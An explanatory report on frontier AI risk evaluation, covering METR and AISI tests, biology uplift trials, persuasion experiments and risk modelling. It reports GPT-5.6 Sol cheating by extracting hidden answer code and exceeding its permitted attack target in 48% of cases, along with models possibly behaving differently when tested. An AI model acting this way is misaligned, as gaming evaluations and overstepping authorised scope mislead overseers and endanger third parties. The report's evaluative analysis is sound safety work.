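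GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent program. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours;
- 71 hours if METR leaves out the attempts that involved cheating, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours;
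- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

The upper end of the second interval is over five years of full-time work, because leaving out those attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives too high a figure if the model cheated because it couldn't solve them. Finding a hidden answer takes skill, but that skill doesn't help with work that has no written answer to find.

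METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion may well be correct, but it is based on METR's wider judgement rather than the test.

A test can also become too easy. Only six tasks in AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the low token limit. The set can therefore show that the model handles tasks of that length, but not the limit of its ability. The times are also uncertain, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

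### How close a simulated attack comes to a real one

AISI's ranges are probably the closest published tests to a real cyberattack, because the model has to complete a long sequence of steps without help. This is much harder than performing each step in isolation. A model that got each of 32 steps right 96% of the time would complete all of them in about 27% of its attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks in April, but finished The Last Ones in 30% of its attempts.

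The Last Ones still leaves out much of what makes an attack difficult. The model starts with access to the network, which is small and has deliberate weaknesses. No defenders are watching, there is little defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

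AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, and a technical fault cut short one more GPT-6 Astra run.

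Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions, so chance is no longer a serious worry. More runs would make that figure more precise, but they wouldn't show how well the conditions match a real company's. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of the differences, some of which would make a real attack harder than the test and others easier.

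| Difference from a real attack | Likely effect on success in the test |
|---|---|
| No person or AI system responded to the intrusion | Made it easier |
| A set-up error gave the models access to internal systems at the start | Made it easier |
| Some Windows security features were off for technical reasons | Made it easier |
| The models' safeguards were off | Made it easier than with the public versions |
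| No human expert guided the models | Made it harder |
| AISI did not try better agent software or larger budgets | Made it harder |
| The network had no cloud services, real users or outdated systems | Unclear |

AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This reasonably describes the models' ability in this simulation, since better tools or a larger budget could only help. But the models might succeed less often against real companies, where somebody may notice the attack and shut it down.

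The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The test had no defenders, but that offers little reassurance to a company with outdated software and nobody monitoring its alarms.

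The low cost makes the result more worrying. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Code's rules on protecting models from theft describe non-state outside attackers with budgets of up to €1 million. That would pay for thousands of such runs, if the attackers could get hold of a model without safeguards.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability tests measure what a model can do when somebody tells it to. The Code also requires developers to examine propensities, or what a model tends to do, such as deceiving people or disregarding the law. When a criminal misuses a model, the criminal supplies the intention, so the risk depends mainly on what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The risk that humans lose control of a model also depends on its propensities, because a model that could evade supervision is a smaller risk if it almost never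 tries.

Testers measure a model's ability by looking for the prompts and tools that produce its best performance, but to measure its tendencies they need situations like those it will meet in normal use. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol produced some evidence about both, because the cheating that spoiled the time-horizon measurement also revealed a tendency to break the rules of a task. METR cautions that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

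OpenAI built a test of a similar tendency after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%.

The 48% result is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol had the tendency, but the 0% result is weaker evidence that GPT-6 Astra lacks it. A run of 100 cases without a violation would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and a different kind of task might trigger the behaviour. Reassuring results are also weaker evidence because models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave differently elsewhere.

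METR took some reassurance from GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour because it was fairly open and OpenAI had detected and reported it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR is right that good behaviour in a test has more than one possible explanation, though that is no reason to prefer a model that cheats.

A platform's prevalence figure comes from a random sample, whereas OpenAI chose the situations in such a test. GPT-5.6 Sol's 48% doesn't mean the model would exceed its permissions in 48% of ordinary jobs, because few ordinary jobs are impossible. To estimate the rate for ordinary jobs, OpenAI would need a sample of the jobs people give the model.

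## What do uplift studies show about misuse by people?

Researchers run uplift studies to find out how much a model adds to what people can already do with a search engine. These studies compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

### How an uplift study works

In an uplift study, researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers in a threat scenario, such as novices with no laboratory training, and randomly assign them to two groups. The treatment group can use the model and the internet, while the control group has only the internet. Both groups attempt the same task, and ideally the assessors don't know who had the model.

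Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a harmless proxy task that needs similar skills. The task may be writing a plan, answering exam questions or carrying out a real laboratory procedure with safe materials.

Researchers often report the result as a risk ratio, the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. If 15% of participants succeed with the model and 10% without it, the ratio is 1.5. The ratio can fall below 1, because a confident wrong answer from the model can set a novice back by days. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises the word "uplift" for presuming that the effect is an improvement. It recommends that researchers instead name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. Without these details, nobody can check a claim that a model "provides uplift".

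Keeping the control group away from AI is also getting harder. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and participants can open a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, lists both problems. If the control group gets help from AI too, the difference between the groups' results shrinks and the trial underestimates what the model adds.

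### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using non-hazardous substitutes. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, so they had to find a method and pick the right materials from a long list.

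Of these participants, 77 could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked on their devices. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers divided them into groups.

The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with the models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%).

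The models looked more helpful on individual tasks. People who had them did better on four of the five, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, and those with the models succeeded about six days sooner. This difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. But excluding people after the groups have formed can make the groups less comparable, and the researchers didn't adjust for the higher chance of a false positive when testing several tasks.

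After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an assumption about plausible effects and updates it with the data. They estimate that models made people about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that there is about an 85% probability that the models helped at all. This is fair evidence of a modest benefit, but it deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

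Records of participants' actions help explain why the models didn't make a bigger difference. On one core task, people with models asked for materials sooner than people without them but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

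### Why "no significant difference" is not proof of safety

A trial's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. But the tasks proved much harder than expected, and success rates in both groups were so low that the trial had far less power to detect a difference between them.

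If models really doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, about four people in a group of this size would succeed without a model and about eight with one. But if four succeeded without a model, at least 12 would have to succeed with one for the difference to be significant under the test that Hong and colleagues used. Across all possible results, the trial had only about a one in five chance of detecting the doubling. Hong and colleagues calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, starting from the 6.6% success rate they observed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 380 people per group, five times as many as this one had.

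The main result is also very uncertain. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not let 40% of novices complete the core tasks, but a developer would be wrong to cite it as proof that the models gave no help.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot, goes further and argues that statistical power and formal tests make no sense for uplift studies. It says researchers should instead describe in detail how a model changes the way people work. Hong and colleagues learned a lot from such descriptions. But a developer who claims that a risk is acceptable needs an upper limit on how much the model adds, and descriptions can't provide one. *STREAM (ChemBio)*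 more usefully recommends that small trials report what size of effect they could and could not have detected.

### Written plans and laboratory work

The first well-known trials involved only written plans. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small groups plan an attack with or without a language model. RAND, the research institute that published the study, reported that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk.

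OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a similar trial with 50 biologists and 50 students, who worked individually. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to a statistical correction that changed which results counted as significant. Such corrections make researchers who test many outcomes less likely to mistake chance for a real effect, but they also make real effects easier to miss, which favours a developer testing its own product for danger.

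By 2025 the written trials had begun to show more uplift. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The company's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people using a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored much higher than people with only the internet and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. Each group had only eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Partly because of its tests, Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out the danger and released the model with stricter protections.

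The largest effect comes from tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices answered biology questions and solved design and coding problems, some of which took many hours. Those who could use models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who could not (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, although the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

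Both this trial and the laboratory trial used models from 2025, so newer models don't explain the difference between 4.16 and 1.4. The participants and scoring also differed, but the difference in tasks probably matters most. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. A novice can do well on such a task by passing on the model's answer, so the result largely reflects the model's ability. In the laboratory, novices have to do the physical work themselves, and many of the skills are easier to learn from a video than from text.

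Laboratory work also lets people correct bad information, because they can search again when an experiment fails, whereas a written plan is never tried out. Over eight weeks the internet group had time to catch up, which would explain why models sometimes made people faster without making many more of them succeed.

Laboratory trials are also more likely to miss a real effect. In an invented example, a model raises the share of novices with a sound plan from 20% to 80%, but only one in ten of those with a sound plan can carry it out. Success then rises from 2% to 8%. Both rates quadruple, but the difference shrinks from 60 percentage points to 6. A trial the size of the one Hong and colleagues ran would detect a 6-point difference only about a third of the time.

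The written trials therefore probably exaggerate how much models help a novice do the whole job, and the laboratory trial may have missed some of the help they give. Anthropic calls its written trials imperfect proxies, partly because they leave out practical skill and access to materials. Anthropic's first laboratory pilot, in 2024, had eight participants and found no sign of uplift, but even those with only the internet did surprisingly well at the basic tasks, which left little room to show improvement.

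Doubt about written plans remains even with newer models. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety tests for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a written virology trial from 2026. People who used that model made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. None produced a complete protocol. Since people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, some of these differences may be due to chance.

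### How far a trial resembles an attack

Hong and colleagues' participants earned an hourly wage, worked four hours a day, and could not study the subject at home or ask anyone for help. A real attacker might work for a year and would care much more about the outcome. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives can strongly affect how well participants do. An average over 77 ordinary novices also gives little evidence of what the most capable and determined person in a thousand could do, and that is the person to worry about.

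Participants may also get less help from a model than it can give. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. The Code's standard is to match what an attacker could get from the model, and four hours of training may not be enough to meet it. Hong and colleagues say that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

In other respects the trial was easier than an attack. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and they split the procedure into separate tasks that participants did not have to combine. METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the trial, concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world. The trial also tested only novices. A model might help a team of trained biologists much more,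 since they can recognise its mistakes, but METR expects trials with experts to be considerably harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is hard to define.

Even a perfect trial would soon be out of date. Developers launched four new frontier models while this trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. METR says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, whereas a developer often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker automated tests that developers apply to each model. If a trial finds a problem, the developer can tighten the model's safeguards. That would not work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies people already have.

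Outsiders can check some trials much better than others. Hong and colleagues registered their plans in advance, had an independent statistician assign the groups, and published their analysis code. Anthropic's public account of its written trial describes the scoring scheme only in outline. There are good reasons not to publish a detailed guide to what makes an attack plan work, but readers therefore have to trust the graders.

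Developers also have an interest in the outcome. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the laboratory trial, and staff from several developers helped with its design and operations. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders gave advice but had no authority over the design. It is hard to see how a sponsor could have biased the main result, because the grading was blinded and the trial was registered in advance. Anthropic's trial had fewer such protections, but commercial interest is an unlikely explanation for its result, because that result led Anthropic to adopt stricter safeguards.

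### Persuasion, where the test is close to the harm

Biology studies always measure a stand-in for the harm. Researchers can get much closer to measuring the harm itself when they study harmful manipulation, another risk named in the Code, because they can safely try to change a volunteer's mind about a policy.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a model or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

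| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, compared with control (points) | Models' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. These experiments had far more statistical power than the laboratory trial because most groups of persuaders had about 1,000 conversations, and outcomes were measured on a scale instead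 of by counting rare successes.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. When they had to write at human speed and length, they did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people had little sense of when a persuader was making things up.

The experiments measure persuasion, which is not always manipulation. A model that changes someone's mind with accurate facts may leave them better informed. Whether it does harm depends on the content of its messages and on who is using it. The experiments did not test a real influence campaign.

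The models' effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. A single conversation shortly before a vote could still matter, and the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

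The UK's AI Security Institute funded the work and employs several of the researchers. It has no model to sell, which removes one of the conflicts of interest in the biology trials. Hackenburg and colleagues published the data and code, so others can recompute the results. The Institute does not allow most of the transcripts to be shared, because they often contain personal data and somebody could use them to train a more persuasive model.

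These experiments compare a model with a person, whereas the biology trials compare people who have a model with people who don't. Comparing a model with a person is right for a campaign that would otherwise hire canvassers, because the model adds only the amount by which it outperforms them. A campaign that could never afford canvassers would otherwise have had no conversations, so the model's whole effect counts. But participants in the policy experiments were paid to chat for a median of 14 minutes, and most voters would probably end the chat much sooner.

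## How are harms that have not yet happened estimated, and how much evidence is enough to act?

An uplift study can show how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a task. To estimate the harm, a developer also has to know how many people would try, how often, and how much damage each success would cause. A risk model combines these quantities into a single figure, often the expected damage per year. Few of these quantities are well recorded, so much of the input is expert judgement.

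### How a risk model works

The simplest risk model multiplies four factors. In this invented example, criminal groups break into companies' networks and extort money, first without a new AI model and then with it.

| Factor | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | €500,000 | €500,000 |
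| Expected damage per year | €10 million | €27 million |

The model adds €17 million a year to the risk, making it 2.7 times what it was. An uplift study would have measured only the third row, the chance of success, which is 1.5 times what it was. Nobody can run a trial to find out how many more people will turn to crime because a chatbot has made it easier.

Suppose each of the four factors could be three times higher or lower than its estimate. The product would be off by a factor of 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81, only if all four estimates were wrong by the full amount in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some usually cancel out. On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum, and the uncertainty of a sum of *n* independent and equally uncertain terms grows with √*n*. With four factors, √4 is 2, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 3<sup>2</sup>, or 9, in either direction.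 This gives a range of €3 million to €243 million around the €27 million estimate.

Better evidence on one factor reduces the overall uncertainty only modestly. If a perfect trial established the chance of success exactly, the other three factors would still leave the result uncertain by a factor of 3<sup>√3</sup>, or about 6.7. The errors may also not be independent. An expert who overestimates the number of attackers may also overestimate their skill, which pushes the uncertainty back towards 81.

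Relative claims are more reliable than absolute ones, because a mistake that changes both columns by the same factor cancels out. If there are really 300 groups without the model and 450 with it, the risk is still 2.7 times what it was. But a ratio doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable, since nearly tripling a tiny risk may not matter much.

### What the Code asks for

The Code of Practice requires developers to build a model of each systemic risk from their scenarios, and to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They must use "state-of-the-art" methods, but the Code doesn't name any. Their sources of background information can include incident databases, forecasts of general trends and expert panels.

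According to the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers may pool their forecasts. They must state their assumptions, which the AI Office can check when the date arrives. The experts who chaired the drafting worried that the Office lacked the staff to follow developments in frontier AI, and recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

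However, developers need not base the decision to release a model on an estimate of harm. The Code requires them to define their risk tiers by capability and allows, but does not require, them to include risk estimates. A developer can therefore set a rule that a certain test result triggers certain safeguards. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that such a rule does not show how much the safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient.

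### A published model of cyber risk

Murray works at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by elite state teams. They first used threat reports and past cases to estimate the four factors for each kind of attack when the attackers use little or no AI. They divided each attack into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and multiplied the chances of success at each step to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

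They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular problems from two benchmarks. One benchmark consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and the other consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine considered one scenario, in which criminals lock the data of a small or medium-sized company and demand a ransom. The scenario had ten factors, each to be estimated at five levels of AI ability, so a complete set was 50 estimates per expert. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again.

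To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly drew random values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them. This way, an expert's general optimism or pessimism carried through to the result instead of averaging out.

Repeating this with human experts for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much time, so a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated five experts instead. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times as large as the model's.

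The results suggest that the AI of autumn 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two it appeared to lower the risk, partly because the language model had replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. This removed the small chance of very high values and so reduced the average. That is a good reason to distrust the individual figures, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

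Their model also leaves out improvements that defenders might make in response and the possibility that an AI model's safeguards stop the attacker, so it may overstate the risk. On the other hand, experts find it hard to allow for rare disasters when they estimate an average, and a few enormous attacks could account for much of the total damage. Murray and colleagues think decision-makers might prefer to know the probability that damage exceeds a given amount.

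Such a model is useful mainly because other people can challenge its assumptions. A critic who thinks the nine experts overestimated the number of attackers can replace that figure and see how much the result changes.

### Asking experts about an epidemic

The cyber model starts from crimes that happen every day, but *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that some AI risks, such as loss of control, have no precedent. It concludes that early estimates must rely heavily on experts, and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because engineers have decades of data on how valves and pumps fail, and an AI model, unlike a valve, might try to get around safety measures.

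The best-known study of this kind on AI and biology is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. It asked them to estimate the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. It then asked how their estimates would change if language models gained certain abilities, or if governments and companies took certain precautions.

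The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if models had several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, it fell to about 0.4%.

Taken literally, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year (1.2% of 100,000). But the experts gave conditional forecasts, which do not quite estimate how much of the rise the chatbots themselves would cause. A world in which chatbots match top virologists probably also has better laboratory equipment and specialised software, and some experts may have taken those into account.

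Most of the experts did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030, but when the Institute had the test run in 2025, OpenAI's o3 already matched them. By the experts' reasoning, the higher figure might therefore already apply. However, the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran that summer found that models of the same generation helped novices modestly at most, so the written test may have been a poor indicator of danger.

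The Forecasting Research Institute also had forecasters predict the result of that trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most of them slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the outcome. Their estimates also moved closer together once they knew the result and each other's forecasts. They thought that if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful, an outbreak would be twice as likely. The overall risk would not necessarily rise fivefold, because many outbreaks would not involve novices with chatbots.

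### How accurate the forecasters have been

Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives 80% to something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.04. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.64. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. A single score is weak evidence of skill, since about one in five of the events to which a good forecaster gives 80% won't happen, but skill begins to show in the average score over a hundred questions.

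Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI test scores. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well the best model would do on MATH, a set of competition problems, by the middle of 2022. The forecasters expected 12.7%, but the best model scored 50.3%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments) put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and subject experts put it at 8.6%. Two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025.

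Forecasts of how much AI helps people with their work, by contrast, have sometimes been too high. In early 2025, METR tested experienced programmers on their own projects with and without AI tools. Experts had predicted that the tools would cut the time per task by nearly 40%, but the programmers took 19% longer with them. In the laboratory trial, far fewer novices with models completed the core tasks than its designers had predicted. These are only two trials of early tools, and better tools may already produce different results. Still, they suggest that a risk model could underestimate what AI will be able to do next year and overestimate how much that helps an attacker, and the two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

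It is also unclear whose forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the subject experts' forecasts of AI progress were more accurate than the superforecasters', but the superforecasters were more accurate than the biosecurity and virology experts in forecasting the laboratory trial.

Scores of this kind cannot settle a dispute about a rare catastrophe. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic for the record to favour a yearly risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by 20 to 1. Researchers can score the same experts on events that come sooner, such as test results and trials, and give more weight to those who do well. This is sensible, but it assumes that skill at forecasting near-term events carries over to rare catastrophes. The Institute later compared participants' scores in its 2022 tournament with their views on long-term catastrophe and found no clear relationship.

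### The dispute over acting before the evidence is in

In January 2025 the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 countries, described an "evidence dilemma" for regulators. Measures that governments take early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary. But if governments wait for stronger evidence, AI may advance so quickly that the evidence arrives too late to prevent the harm.

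Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of proof leads regulators to systematically neglect some risks. Harms that are easy to measure, or that have happened before, will always have more evidence behind them. Companies also decide much of what outsiders can see. The paper notes that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation.

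The comparison with tobacco shows that a demand for evidence can be a tactic. It doesn't show that the demand is wrong for chatbots, because there was already considerable evidence by the mid-1960s that cigarettes were harmful, and there is much less evidence that chatbots will cause an epidemic. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, found the studies available then "nascent, often speculative in nature". Larger trials have appeared since, but the size of the risk remains very uncertain.

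In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and other AI researchers argue that policy should rest on scientific evidence and also help produce more of it. They propose encouraging developers to test models before release, requiring more openness about safety practices, protecting outside researchers from legal threats and monitoring harms after release.

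Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell propose much the same. Their 15 goals for regulators include registering models, reporting incidents, outside assessments and protecting whistleblowers. Such rules make developers disclose information without restricting what they may build, so the case for them doesn't depend on proof that a catastrophe is likely. Both groups would probably support most of the Code's reporting duties.

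People still disagree about whether to restrict models before there is strong evidence of harm. A restriction based on a guess can miss its target, and the AI Act's computing threshold may soon cover far too many models. Supporters of early restrictions reply that some decisions, such as letting anyone download a model, can't be reversed.

Other critics say speculation about future disasters distracts from harms people already suffer. When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that regulators should deal with present harms, such as worker exploitation and the spread of synthetic media. A *Nature* editorial made a similar complaint that year.

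Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about the public's worries but little evidence about regulators, who have a fixed number of staff and may have to choose between working on catastrophic risks and immediate harms.

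EU law offers some support to both sides. The AI Act's duties on systemic risk do not cover fake nude pictures made with ordinary image models, but lawmakers later dealt with those separately and kept the duties on catastrophic risk.

How strong the evidence needs to be also depends on what the precaution costs, so a wide range of estimates may be enough to justify a cheap measure but not an expensive one. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of an attack that does €10 billion of damage. If the safeguard costs €20 million a year, it pays for itself only if the yearly probability of an attack without it is above 0.4%. Expert estimates ranging from 0.1% to 2% don't settle whether it is worth buying. If it costs €1 million a year, the probability need only be above 0.02%, so the safeguard is worth buying even on the lowest of these estimates.

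The Code favours early action. One of its recitals recognises the precautionary principle for risks that developers cannot yet fully assess from scientific data. Under the same recital, developers should take account of current trends in research and adoption. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which oversees the EU's financial system, also acted on a forecast. Its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models* (2026) describes how AI shortens the time that institutions have to repair a flaw before attackers exploit it. The ESRB warns that systemic cyber risk could rise permanently if many institutions were hit at once. A warning imposes little burden, so issuing one is reasonable even though nobody can yet quantify the danger.

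### The same question for platforms

The DSA covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so a platform can't wait for proof of harm before acting. In its second yearly overview, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) distinguishes the risk of harm from harm that has occurred, and states that a risk is enough to oblige a platform to reduce it. The measures must still be proportionate and respect freedom of expression, which limits how far a platform should go on weak evidence. For example, removing every post that might cause harm would restrict people's freedom of expression.

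The Board's first overview says that it "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", and the second repeats the sentence. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, by Ann-Kathrin Watolla of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, quotes this sentence from the first overview but argues that the overview dealt only with risks that had already materialised and so ignored foreseeable threats. Watolla appears to have misread the sentence, which means nearly the opposite.

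Her more serious criticisms don't depend on that reading. The law requires the Board to identify and assess the most prominent and recurrent risks, but Watolla finds that the first overview summarises what companies wrote without examining which risks are more common or how they vary between countries. It also lists companies' safeguards without assessing whether they work. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) likewise describes the overview as a recap of what companies and outside groups had already said publicly.

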